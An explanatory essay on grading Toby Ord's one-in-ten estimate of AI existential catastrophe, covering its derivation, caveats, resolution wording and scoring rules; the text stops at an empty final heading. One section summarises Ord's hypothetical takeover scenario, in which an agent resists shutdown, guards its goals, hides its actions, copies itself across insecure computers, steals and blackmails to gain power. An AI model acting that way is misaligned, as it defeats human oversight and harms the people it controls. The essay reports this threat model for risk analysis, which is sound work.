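# Scoring Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential catastrophe from AI

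## What Ord estimated and how he reached one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned artificial intelligence (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values) within the next 100 years at about 1 in 10. Forecasters normally grade a forecast by waiting to see whether the event happens and comparing the result with the probability they gave. That is hard to do with Ord's estimate because the period runs to about 2120, nothing like the event has happened before, and the worst version of it would leave nobody to record the result. Any other way of grading the estimate has to start from what Ord meant by it and how he reached it.

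### The book and its table of risks

Ord came to the subject from global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. He wrote *The Precipice* for general readers and moved most of the technical qualifications into endnotes and appendices. It came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March.

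Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia also counts. A new dark age does not count, however terrible, if people eventually recover from it.

Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anyone dies. With an asteroid, that moment is the last date on which a deflection mission or a stockpile of food could still have worked. He also uses "humanity" broadly. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he included humanity's "rightful heirs", who might be digital beings, so long as they could fulfil the potential that humans have. Whether a future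 in which AI systems succeed human beings is a catastrophe therefore depends on which systems they are and what they do with the future.

In Table 6.1 of the book, Ord gives his best guess at the chance that each source of risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
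| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
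| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

"Other human-made risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Adding up all the human-made risks gives about 19%. Treating them as independent and correcting for overlap gives about 18%, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6, or about 17%. AI makes up more than half of that total. Ord puts its risk at a hundred times that of nuclear war and a thousand times that of all natural risks together.

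The entries rest on very different kinds of evidence. Astronomers have found four near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, which they believe is all of them, and have plotted their paths. For natural risks as a whole, Ord uses the age of *Homo sapiens*, which is about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the true rate must be far lower.

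Nobody has such a count or track record for AI, so the 1 in 10 is a credence, a measure of how strongly a person believes something, rather than a measured frequency. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had used the table to separate his subjective estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that he did not expect his few pages on each risk to compel anyone to accept his numbers. He gave them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book on the subject and describe the dangers only in words like "serious", which a reader could take to mean a one-in-a-million chance or a far higher one.

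Ord does not know what probability someone better informed than anyone alive would assign to a catastrophe from AI, so he spreads his belief over a broad range of possible values and takes the average, which is 10%. He added that a small amount of new evidence could change the large, uncertain entries in his table the most.

### One in two, then one in five

In the book's short account of the AI figure, Ord starts from what he calls the overall view of the expert community: something like a 1 in 2 chance that people will develop AI agents capable of outperforming humans in almost every task in the coming century. He puts no number there on what happens next. The second number comes from the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, where he split the estimate in two. He gave a chance of about 50% that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and then an 80% chance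 that humanity gets through the transition still in charge of its future. An 80% chance of getting through is a 20% chance of failing, so:

P(catastrophe) = P(such agents) × P(catastrophe, given such agents) = 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

So the 1 in 5 is Ord's own estimate, though he stated its complement. Michael Aird's public database of such published estimates (Aird, 2020) lists the 20% as a separate conditional estimate and cites the interview.

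It is less clear how much to rely on the formula. Ord introduced it by saying "you can look at my 10% as" the product of the two parts, which could equally well describe a calculation or a gloss on an overall judgement he had already made. His wording of the first factor also varies slightly, between "outperforming humans in almost every task" and "more intelligent than humanity". In the formula, a catastrophe caused by AI below that level has probability zero.

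The first factor has the better evidence. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 300 leading machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061 and a 10% chance as early as 2025. Ord takes these figures to show what experts find plausible, and warns against reading them as dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. He also notes how much the experts disagreed.

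Taken literally, the survey would support a first factor above one half, since 2061 leaves almost sixty years of Ord's century. But Aird notes that small changes in how the surveyors asked their questions produced apparently inconsistent answers about timing. Given such data, one half is a reasonable and fairly cautious round number. Ord also told his interviewers that surveys of the public come out at about 50%, and that anyone with a wildly different figure should have to defend it.

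The second factor has much less support, and rests first on an analogy with other animals. Ord argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own future because of their mental abilities and the cooperation those abilities make possible. If people build agents that surpass them in almost every domain, they give up the advantage that put them in charge. He thinks they should then expect to lose control unless they have a very good plan for keeping it.

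In Ord's scenario, developers train an agent by rewarding it for certain results, as they commonly do now. Human values are too subtle to write down as a reward, and nobody can yet infer them in full from human behaviour, so even a well-meaning developer would produce an agent with a flawed copy of them. Other developers might aim at profit or victory in war. Ord expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to resist being switched off, because that would cut off its reward. For similar reasons, he expects it to protect its goals from alteration, gather resources and hide what it is doing until people can no longer stop it. It could gain power without robots by leaving thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, taking over millions more, stealing money, and paying or blackmailing people to act for it. Ord says human hackers and criminals have already done each of these things. The agent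 would then have the power of a large criminal underworld. Ord calls the final step, from there to global power, more speculative. It might happen through new weapons, manipulation of world leaders, or the agent improving its own intelligence.

The catastrophe Ord has in mind is the permanent loss of control over the future, which need not kill anyone. He told Robert Wiblin and colleagues explicitly that he was not claiming that AI is an extinction risk, and suggested that an AI that had gone badly wrong might well want to keep humans around as the most interesting thing within its reach. Wiblin had presented the table to listeners as a list of chances of human extinction, which is an easy misreading. Ord also mentions other dangers from AI, such as a slow handover of power or deliberate misuse, and readers dispute whether the 1 in 10 includes them.

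By his own account, Ord gets from this story to one in five by starting with a wide range. Given that agents smarter than humans exist, he sees some reasonable chance, "somewhere between 5% and 95%", that humanity will not stay in control. He rejects starting from a tiny probability and demanding proof before raising it. He says that may serve a purpose in scientific debate, but a rational person should take a realistic stance rather than a sceptical one. He then notes that the people trying to align AI with human values are finding it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so he finds it hard to put the chance of success above 80%.

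Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that a 20% chance of disaster is itself a strong claim when the disaster would come from people's own actions and almost nobody would want it. Ord agreed, and added that if the danger were obvious, one would hope that nobody would switch the system on. But he did not think people could count on that, mainly because the danger will probably never be obvious. The arguments may justify a 20% estimate while some developers put the risk at 2%, and those developers, under commercial or military pressure, will be the ones who go ahead. He also pointed to nuclear weapons, which states built and renewed even though they could destroy everyone involved.

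This argument supports a substantial probability, but it doesn't favor 20% over 10% or 40%. The expert surveys that support the first factor are only partly helpful in choosing a figure. Half the researchers in the Grace survey put the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" long-run impact at 5% or more. Ord finds that remarkable, and it does show that worry about AI was not a fringe position, but the 5% median is a quarter of his own 20%. Taking both factors from that survey's respondents, as Ord took the first, would give 1/2 × 1/20, or 2.5%.

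Another survey of AI experts, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016, fits Ord's estimate better. Aird records a mean of 18% for an "existential catastrophe", assuming that human-level machine intelligence exists at some point. A few very worried respondents raise a mean more than a median, so the gap between 5% and 18% need not reflect a difference of opinion between the two groups. Some respondents may also have taken "extremely bad" to exclude futures in which people survive comfortably but no longer decide anything, which Ord would include. Either way, the second factor depends most on Ord's own judgement, and it is the first place to look for anyone who wants to dispute the 10%.

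### The caveats

Ord warns readers not to take the numbers in his table as completely objective or precise. He says they should show the right order of magnitude, and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means anything from about 3% to 30%.

Aird thought this was, if anything, too confident. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), he joked "Only a factor of 3?!" and then argued that on questions like these a person might well be uncertain about the order of magnitude itself. A commenter on his post suggested an explanation for the factor. Rounding a number to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes it by at most a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16, so "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" would be the same claim. This explanation fits the 1 in 10 for AI, though some entries, such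 as 1 in 30 and 1 in 50, are not powers of ten.

Aird also noticed that the uncertainty is lopsided where the estimate is already high. The true risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than Ord's figure, but it cannot be a hundred times higher, because no probability exceeds 1.

Ord's estimates also take into account how he expects people to respond to the risks. Many readers instead take a risk estimate to mean the chance of disaster if everybody carries on as before. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his guess on that assumption would be about 1 in 3 for the total risk, twice the published figure. He halved it because he expects humanity to respond as the technologies mature and near misses make the danger hard to ignore. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove. He preferred the lower figure partly because "business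 as usual" is hard to define, and partly because an ordinary probability is a best guess about what will happen, including how people respond.

The 1 in 10 for AI therefore already includes a forecast of safety research, regulation and public alarm, including any alarm the book itself might cause. If governments and companies take AI risk seriously and nothing goes wrong, that would not show that Ord overestimated the danger, because he expected some such response. In the interview, he gave the business-as-usual figure for all risks together and did not say how much of the difference was due to AI.

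Ord says that some of his colleagues give higher figures than he does and some lower, and he imagines a sceptic who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100. He does not think the two of them are far apart, since it would not take very much evidence to move a person from one figure to the other, and either would make AI risk a key global priority. A probability of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99, and 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9, so the sceptic would reach Ord's position after seeing evidence that is 11 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. In the interview he said much the same about someone at 2%, who would need evidence with a ratio of between 5 and 6. Ord's remark does not settle whether evidence that strong about AI is easy to find.

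The estimate is also slightly older than its publication date. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a later essay on how the risks had changed since the book, Ord explained that he had to finalise the text long before it appeared. By his reckoning, it reflects the world of about 2019.

### Earlier published estimates

Ord was not the first to estimate this risk. Attendees at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks answered an informal survey, and Aird reports their median estimates as 5% for human extinction by 2100 as a result of superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. The second figure is close to Ord's 1 in 6. The first is half his AI figure, but it covers only extinction, which Ord does not claim is the likely form of an AI catastrophe, and its period ends about twenty years before his.

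In 2017 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of "a severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. In a 2021 discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which put the risk by 2070 at about 5%, a commenter objected that the 80,000 Hours range was too low because most specialists in AI safety privately gave more than 10%. The report's author replied that this did not match his own evidence. If the commenter was right, Ord's figure looked high in 2020 mainly to people outside the field.

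Other published figures varied more. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a range of 0 to 10% over 100 years. In a 2014 interview, Armstrong had given his own estimate of the chance that humanity would not survive AI as between a third and a half, and said that his number fluctuated. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in 2019 that failures of alignment reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, and called this figure "kind of a random number".

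Ord's 1 in 10 falls within the range of these estimates, at the top of the 80,000 Hours range and well below Armstrong's. The form of his estimate was unusual. He gave one value where others had given a range, attached it to a period, and published it in a popular book next to figures for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, so that readers could compare them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known earlier book on the subject, argues for concern in many steps but never assigns them probabilities.

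The rough agreement among the earlier estimates only weakly supports Ord's. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best method for producing such figures and criticises the field for repeating claims based on poor applications of existing methods. Aird adds that the estimators had probably seen one another's figures and talked at length. Ord had been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since it was founded.

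## Writing the estimate as a question that can be settled

Questions in forecasting tournaments come with resolution criteria, written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Ord attached none to the table in his book. Anyone who wants to score the 1 in 10 has to supply them afterwards, by choosing a deadline, a cause, an event and the exact number to treat as Ord's estimate. These choices matter a great deal. In one study, a group of sceptical forecasters gave a probability about sixty times higher under a broad description of an AI disaster than under a strict one.

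### The deadline

Ord's 100-year period ends around 2120. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) takes the period to run from 2021 to 2120.

Other writers give Ord's estimates as risks by 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad does this in *High risk, low reward*, a paper arguing that high levels of existential risk can make reducing that risk less valuable. He gives Ord's total of one in six as the risk "by 2100", next to two other estimates for that year. Thorstad's argument uses risk per century, so the wrong date doesn't affect it. But a scorer who copied the date would record that no catastrophe had happened when a fifth of the forecast's period was still left.

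The simplest way to convert from one deadline to the other is to assume a constant hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. A 10% risk over 100 years is a 90% chance of getting through, so the risk over 80 years is:

P(by 2100) = 1 − 0.9^(80/100) ≈ 0.081

That gives 8.1% for AI and about 13.6% for Ord's total risk of one in six. The risk in any one year is about 0.1%, so it hardly matters whether the century ends in 2119 or 2120.

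A constant rate suits asteroids, which are equally likely to arrive in any decade, but not Ord's account of AI, in which the danger comes with agents that outperform people. Before such agents exist there is almost no risk, and afterwards people might keep or lose control within a few years. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects historical comparisons for AI disasters and separates the risk per 10 or 50 years from the risk per event, such as an invention. Ord's 1 in 5 is a risk per event, while his 1 in 10 also depends on the event happening within the century his estimate covers.

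The figure for 2100 therefore depends on when Ord expects the agents to arrive, but his "1 in 2" covers the century as a whole. If the 50 percentage points are spread evenly, 40 of them fall before 2100, and a fifth of 40% is 8%. If 45 of them fall before 2100, the figure is 9%. If half of them fall in the last twenty years, it is 5%. These figures assume that people lose control as soon as the agents arrive, and any delay would push more of the risk past 2100. The survey Ord relied on had a 50% chance of such machines by 2061, which suggests that he thought early arrival more likely than late, so 9% is probably closer to his view than 5%.

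Forecasters who have had to date their worries don't spread them evenly either. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. They asked both groups about a cluster of bad outcomes: extinction through AI, a halving of the population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. The median answers were:

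| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups disagree sharply about this century but nearly agree about the next thousand years. A constant hazard rate that produced a 40% risk over the thousand years would produce only about 4% by 2100, a ninth of the concerned group's estimate. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each entry is a separate median.

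In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of AI causing a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, so half the risk falls in the first third of the years to 2100.

A scorer could avoid calendar dates by setting the deadline a fixed time after AGI arrives. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, does this, and forecasters put the probability at 2% in October 2025. Such a question would test only Ord's second factor, the 1 in 5, and would never resolve if AGI never came. The end of 2120 is the deadline that best matches the 1 in 10 as he published it.

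### The cause

Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never states precisely what he means by "unaligned" AI. Aird lists five kinds of trouble that the table entry might cover:

- AI that does not even try to follow the instructions or values of its operators. Ord's main scenario is of this kind, as are those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a system schemes to seize power.
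- AI that tries to do what its operators want and makes a catastrophic mistake along the way.
- AI that does exactly what its operators want, when the operators are malicious or hungry for power.
- AI that serves the values people believe they hold, when these are not what they would value after reflection, or should value.
- AI without goals of its own that causes harm as a by-product of its intended use, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

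Aird then gives three readings of the 10%. It may cover all five kinds, only some because the others add a negligible amount, or only some even though the others add a substantial risk that Ord did not quantify.

Ord does not make clear which AI catastrophes his estimate covers. He focuses on an AI system seizing control because he finds that the most plausible route, and he mentions a slow slide into AI control and deliberate misuse as "other threats". Aird could not tell whether Ord included these in the estimate or only acknowledged them.

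The reading that the other kinds of AI danger are negligible looks the weakest, because Ord's table lists stellar explosions at 1 in a billion and Aird doubts that Ord thought the other AI dangers were smaller than that. Other rows also give some reason to think that the 10% doesn't cover every AI danger. A nuclear war that began because AI had upset the balance between nuclear powers would fit under nuclear war, at 1 in 1,000. A dictatorship that obedient AI made impossible to overthrow would fit under "other human-made risks", which includes dystopian scenarios.

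The 80% that Ord gave in the interview supports a wider reading, because it was the chance of humanity staying in charge of its future. A slow handover would end that control just as a sudden seizure of power would, and arguably so would a dictatorship. The most defensible reading is that the 1 in 10 includes AI that takes power for its own ends, probably includes the slow handover, and probably leaves out most misuse and nuclear instability. Aird suspects that the first four kinds all contribute substantially, so if Ord's figure leaves some of them out, the full risk from AI is higher than 10%.

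How much counting misuse changes the estimate depends on who is forecasting. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group's median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 12% for AI causing it intentionally, 3% for AI causing it unintentionally and 0.5% for people using AI to cause it. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Leaving out misuse would hardly change the concerned group's total, but it would cut the sceptics' total roughly in half.

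A scorer who has chosen a list of causes must still decide when to attribute a disaster to AI. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. If AI spreads into laboratories, armies and power grids, it will have played some part in almost any disaster of the 2090s. If the question said only "caused by AI", Ord would then get credit for a pandemic or a war that he counted separately. A stricter rule would require that AI pursuing its own ends be the main cause.

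### The event

Extinction is easy to recognise, at least in principle. Forecasters usually make it a little easier by choosing a small number of survivors as the threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used 5,000. With so few survivors allowed, several teams gave low probabilities partly because hunting down the last isolated groups would be so hard. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute about the tournament's AI questions, quotes one team's remark that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand people and that two million live in the Sahara. The difficulty of hunting them down is irrelevant to Ord's estimate, because an AI that controlled everything else could leave those people alone and still end humanity's control of its future.

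Collapse and dystopia are much harder to judge because Ord counts them only if they are unrecoverable. That is a claim about all later time, which nobody living through the event can check. Rosenberg and colleagues tried to turn the claim into a measurable condition. Their definition requires world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. Nobody could confirm that until a million years had passed. The definition also leaves out dystopia. If an AI took over the world but kept the economy thriving and a few hundred million people in comfort, the outcome would not meet the definition, although Ord would call it a catastrophe if those people could never regain control.

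Broadening the event raised the sceptics' median probability by a factor of about sixty, from 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 on the strict definition to 7.6% for a cluster of outcomes that includes a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group's median rose from 20% to 35%. The broader cluster is not a better version of Ord's event, since people could recover from a halving of the population, but the comparison shows that a probability means little unless the event is defined.

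Ord also dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come years before any visible event. Suppose that in 2118 an AI system has copied itself so widely that nobody can remove it, but it does nothing openly hostile until 2125. By Ord's definition, the catastrophe happened in 2118, within the century his estimate covers. A scorer checking at the end of 2120 would see nothing wrong and record that no catastrophe had occurred. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people but is not a point of no return.

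A question about control would be closer to what Ord meant than a question about deaths. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when participants would agree that AI had displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that such a displacement would not necessarily be bad. Ord would presumably agree in some cases, because he counts worthy digital successors as part of humanity.

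A usable question therefore needs a judgement about the AI's values as well as its power, and that judgement is hard to write down. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, the researchers concede that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Some sceptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which would not fit any of the criteria cleanly.

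### The number and the band around it

Ord's factor of 3 in either direction gives a band from about 1 in 30 to about 1 in 3. The catastrophe will either happen or not, so the band must describe something other than a range of outcomes.

One commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* took Ord's factor of 3 to describe how far new information could move his own belief. Aird suggested that Ord may only have meant that he would not be surprised if his estimate were off by a factor of 3, which leaves room for larger errors.

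If the band is about Ord's future beliefs, his present estimate limits how likely he can think a large increase is. Somebody who sees a 40% chance that later evidence will convince them the risk is 1 in 3 should already put the risk at 13% or more, because 0.4 × 1/3 is 0.13. With a present estimate of 10%, the chance of such a change can be at most 30%. The band also needs a date, because by the end of the period a well-informed person's probability will be close to 0 or 1, and both are outside the band.

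The band could instead show the range of answers that a better-informed person might give, with 10% as the average. The low answers must then have most of the weight. Equal weights on 1 in 30 and 1 in 3 would average 18%, while an average of 10% requires weights of 78% on the lower value and 22% on the higher. But the score for a single event depends only on the average, so somebody who is sure that the right figure is 10% and somebody split 78 to 22 between the two ends are making the same forecast and will get the same score.

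To make the band gradable, Ord would have to say whose estimate should fall inside it, when, and with what confidence. For example, he might say he is 80% confident that the median estimate of a named expert panel in 2040 will lie between 1 in 30 and 1 in 3. His phrase "could easily" gives no level of confidence, so a scorer should grade the 10% and treat the band as a warning that the figure is imprecise.

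Even the notation can affect an estimate. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement noticed that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions) were probably less susceptible, but had no test to confirm this. Ord's table gives odds, while most estimates people compare with it are percentages.

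### Three draft texts

The following drafts all use the end of 2120 as the deadline and become steadily wider.

The answer to the narrow question is yes if the human population falls below 5,000 before the end of 2120, mainly because of AI that was not doing what its operators wanted.

The middle version is met if the narrow version is met, or if AI systems whose goals conflict with human values take control of the world's main governments, armed forces and economic resources before the end of 2120 and people still cannot overrule them or switch them off ten years later.

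**Broad.** Either the middle text applies, or before the end of 2120 humanity permanently loses most of the future that was open to it in 2020 and would not have lost it without AI. For the second condition, it does not matter who directed the AI or what its goals were.

Each text includes the one before it, so a consistent forecaster must give the middle text at least as high a probability as the narrow one, and the broad text at least as high a probability as the middle one. Ord's 10% belongs with the middle text if it covers only AI that seizes power for itself, and with the broad text if it covers all five of Aird's kinds. It does not belong with the narrow text on any reading, because Ord said he was not claiming that AI is an extinction risk.

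The XPT used two other wordings, both with a 2100 deadline. Forecasters gave the probability that AI would cause extinction, defined as human extinction or a population below 5,000, and the probability that it would cause a catastrophe, defined as the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. The 10% threshold is a convention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes that the Global Challenges Foundation also uses it, while Bostrom and Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage.

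Three imaginary cases separate the five wordings:

| Wording | AI takes over for good and keeps people alive | A dictator uses obedient AI to rule for ever | AI kills a fifth of humanity, which then recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow draft | No | No | No |
| Middle draft | Yes | No | No |
| Broad draft | Yes | Yes | No |
| XPT extinction | No | No | No |
| XPT catastrophe | No | No | Yes |

The XPT's catastrophe wording and Ord's definition give opposite answers in the first and last cases. Hadshar calls Ord's definition "strictly broader" than the XPT's. Ord's definition does cover more events than the XPT's extinction question, but it isn't strictly broader than the catastrophe question. The XPT wording is also looser about the cause, because any AI qualifies, including AI used by a murderer.

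The 10% threshold may still be a useful stand-in, depending on how AI disasters come about. A commenter on Aird's post argued that an AI with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity would probably have the means and motive to kill everyone, in which case the two XPT events would nearly always occur together. Aird disagreed, arguing that in some of the scenarios researchers discuss, a death toll of 5% to 25% is at least as likely as extinction.

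The middle draft fits Ord's main scenario best, but people might regain control in the eleventh year, after the question had resolved as a yes. Judges would also have to decide whether the AI's goals conflict with human values, and after a takeover they would be living under its control. The broad draft comes closest to Ord's definition but is the hardest to settle, because "permanently" again refers to all later time. A panel could only vote on how likely recovery seemed. The narrow draft is the easiest to check but the furthest from what Ord meant.

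Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. Hadshar's comparison of published estimates includes one by James Fodor for an existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" by 2120, the same event and date as Ord's. Fodor puts the probability at 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's one in ten.

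## What a scoring rule can show about one forecast

If a panel agrees at the end of 2120 that no catastrophe has occurred, Fodor's forecast will score better than Ord's. But someone who began equally confident in the two forecasts should end up only about 53% confident in Fodor's, because Ord's gave this outcome a 90% chance and Fodor's gave it nearly 100%. One outcome is enough to rank two forecasts, but it may be very weak evidence about which was right.

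### The Brier score and the log score

The older of the two standard scores comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", predicting whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. He proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives probability p scores (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower is better. Brier added the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice the modern figures.

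The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance scores 2.30 if it happens and 0.105 if it doesn't.

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if the honest report is the only one that does best. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let q be the forecaster's real credence and p the probability she reports. The score she expects is:

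E(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

E(p) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on her report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. Someone who believes Ord's 10% expects a score of 0.09 if they report 10%, 0.098 if they report 1% and 0.144 if they report 1 in 3. The 0.09 comes from their uncertainty about the outcome, and nobody with a credence of 10% can expect a lower score.

Other scores that look reasonable fail this test. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, a person who believed 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for answering honestly and 0.10 for answering zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a similar example with a die, in which a forecaster who knows that a face has a 17% chance does better on average under a naive score by predicting 5%.

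Forecasting sites have made this kind of mistake too. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule on Good Judgment Open and several related sites was improper, and that in some situations a forecaster could gain by entering a probability much higher than the one she believed. The paper also notes that Good Judgment recruited its superforecasters from the top 2% on that site. The superforecasters' records are one reason people set their low AI estimates against Ord's, so the flaw matters here, though it doesn't show that any particular superforecaster exploited it.

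Propriety guarantees only that a forecaster has an incentive to report what she believes. The q in the proof is her belief, however badly she reached it, so a deluded person has the same reason to report honestly as a careful expert. Proper scores suit a credence like Ord's because it is a statement of belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Leonard Savage used proper scores in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

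### What Ord's forecast would score

The table below gives both scores for Ord's 10%, the two ends of his factor-of-3 band, his imaginary sceptic's 1%, and 0.38%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that 0.38% was the median superforecaster's answer to the XPT's extinction question. That question is narrower than Ord's, so the figure is only an example of a low forecast.

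| Forecast | Brier score if catastrophe | Brier score if none | Log score if catastrophe | Log score if none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 1.10 | 0.405 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1 in 30 | 0.934 | 0.0011 | 3.40 | 0.034 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.38% | 0.992 | 0.000014 | 5.57 | 0.004 |

If no catastrophe comes, the sceptic's Brier score will be a hundredth of Ord's (lower is better), but the gap will be only 0.0099 on a scale that runs to 1. Weather forecasters often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the greatest improvement possible. With the sceptic as the reference, Ord's skill score would be −99, which makes a trivial difference look enormous. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores of this form are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

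The likelihood ratio is a better measure of what the outcome shows. Survival has a probability of 0.99 on the sceptic's figure and 0.90 on Ord's, so a safe century would favour the sceptic by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Even a forecast of zero risk would raise the ratio only to 1/0.90, or 1.11, so no forecast can beat Ord's by more than that if the century passes safely. A catastrophe would favour Ord over the 1% sceptic by 10 to 1, and over Fodor by 20,000 to 1. The log score shows these ratios directly, because the gap between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. For Ord and the sceptic after a safe century, the gap is 0.095, the logarithm of 1.1.

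The choice between the two scores depends on which errors matter. Suppose that a precaution costs a fraction c of the loss it would prevent. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above c, so a person who believes 10% should buy precautions that cost up to a tenth of the loss, and a person who believes 1% should buy only those that cost up to a hundredth. They disagree only about precautions that cost between a hundredth and a tenth. Building on a 1989 theorem by Schervish, Gneiting and Raftery show that a well-behaved proper score of a yes-or-no forecast adds up the regret from all such decisions, where regret means money spent on precautions that proved unnecessary or losses that a worthwhile precaution would have prevented. The Brier score gives every value of c the same weight, while the log score weights each by 1/(c(1 − c)), which becomes very large near 0 and 1. If the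 possible loss is humanity's whole future, even a very expensive precaution costs a small fraction of it, so the decisions that matter lie near c = 0, which is a reason to prefer the log score for this question.

The log score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says zero and is wrong. A proper score rewards reporting the average of a range, so a person torn evenly between 1% and 10% should report 5.5%. Reporting 10% would worsen her expected log score by about 0.013 and reporting 1% by about 0.050, so erring high is better than erring low. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the infinite penalty that someone unsure of her estimate does best by going to the higher end of her range, which is not quite right, as they half concede in a note. They argue more convincingly that when a range covers several orders of magnitude, its average lies close to the top, and many people would call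 the median their real belief. Ord's 10% is an average of this kind.

### One score and a long record

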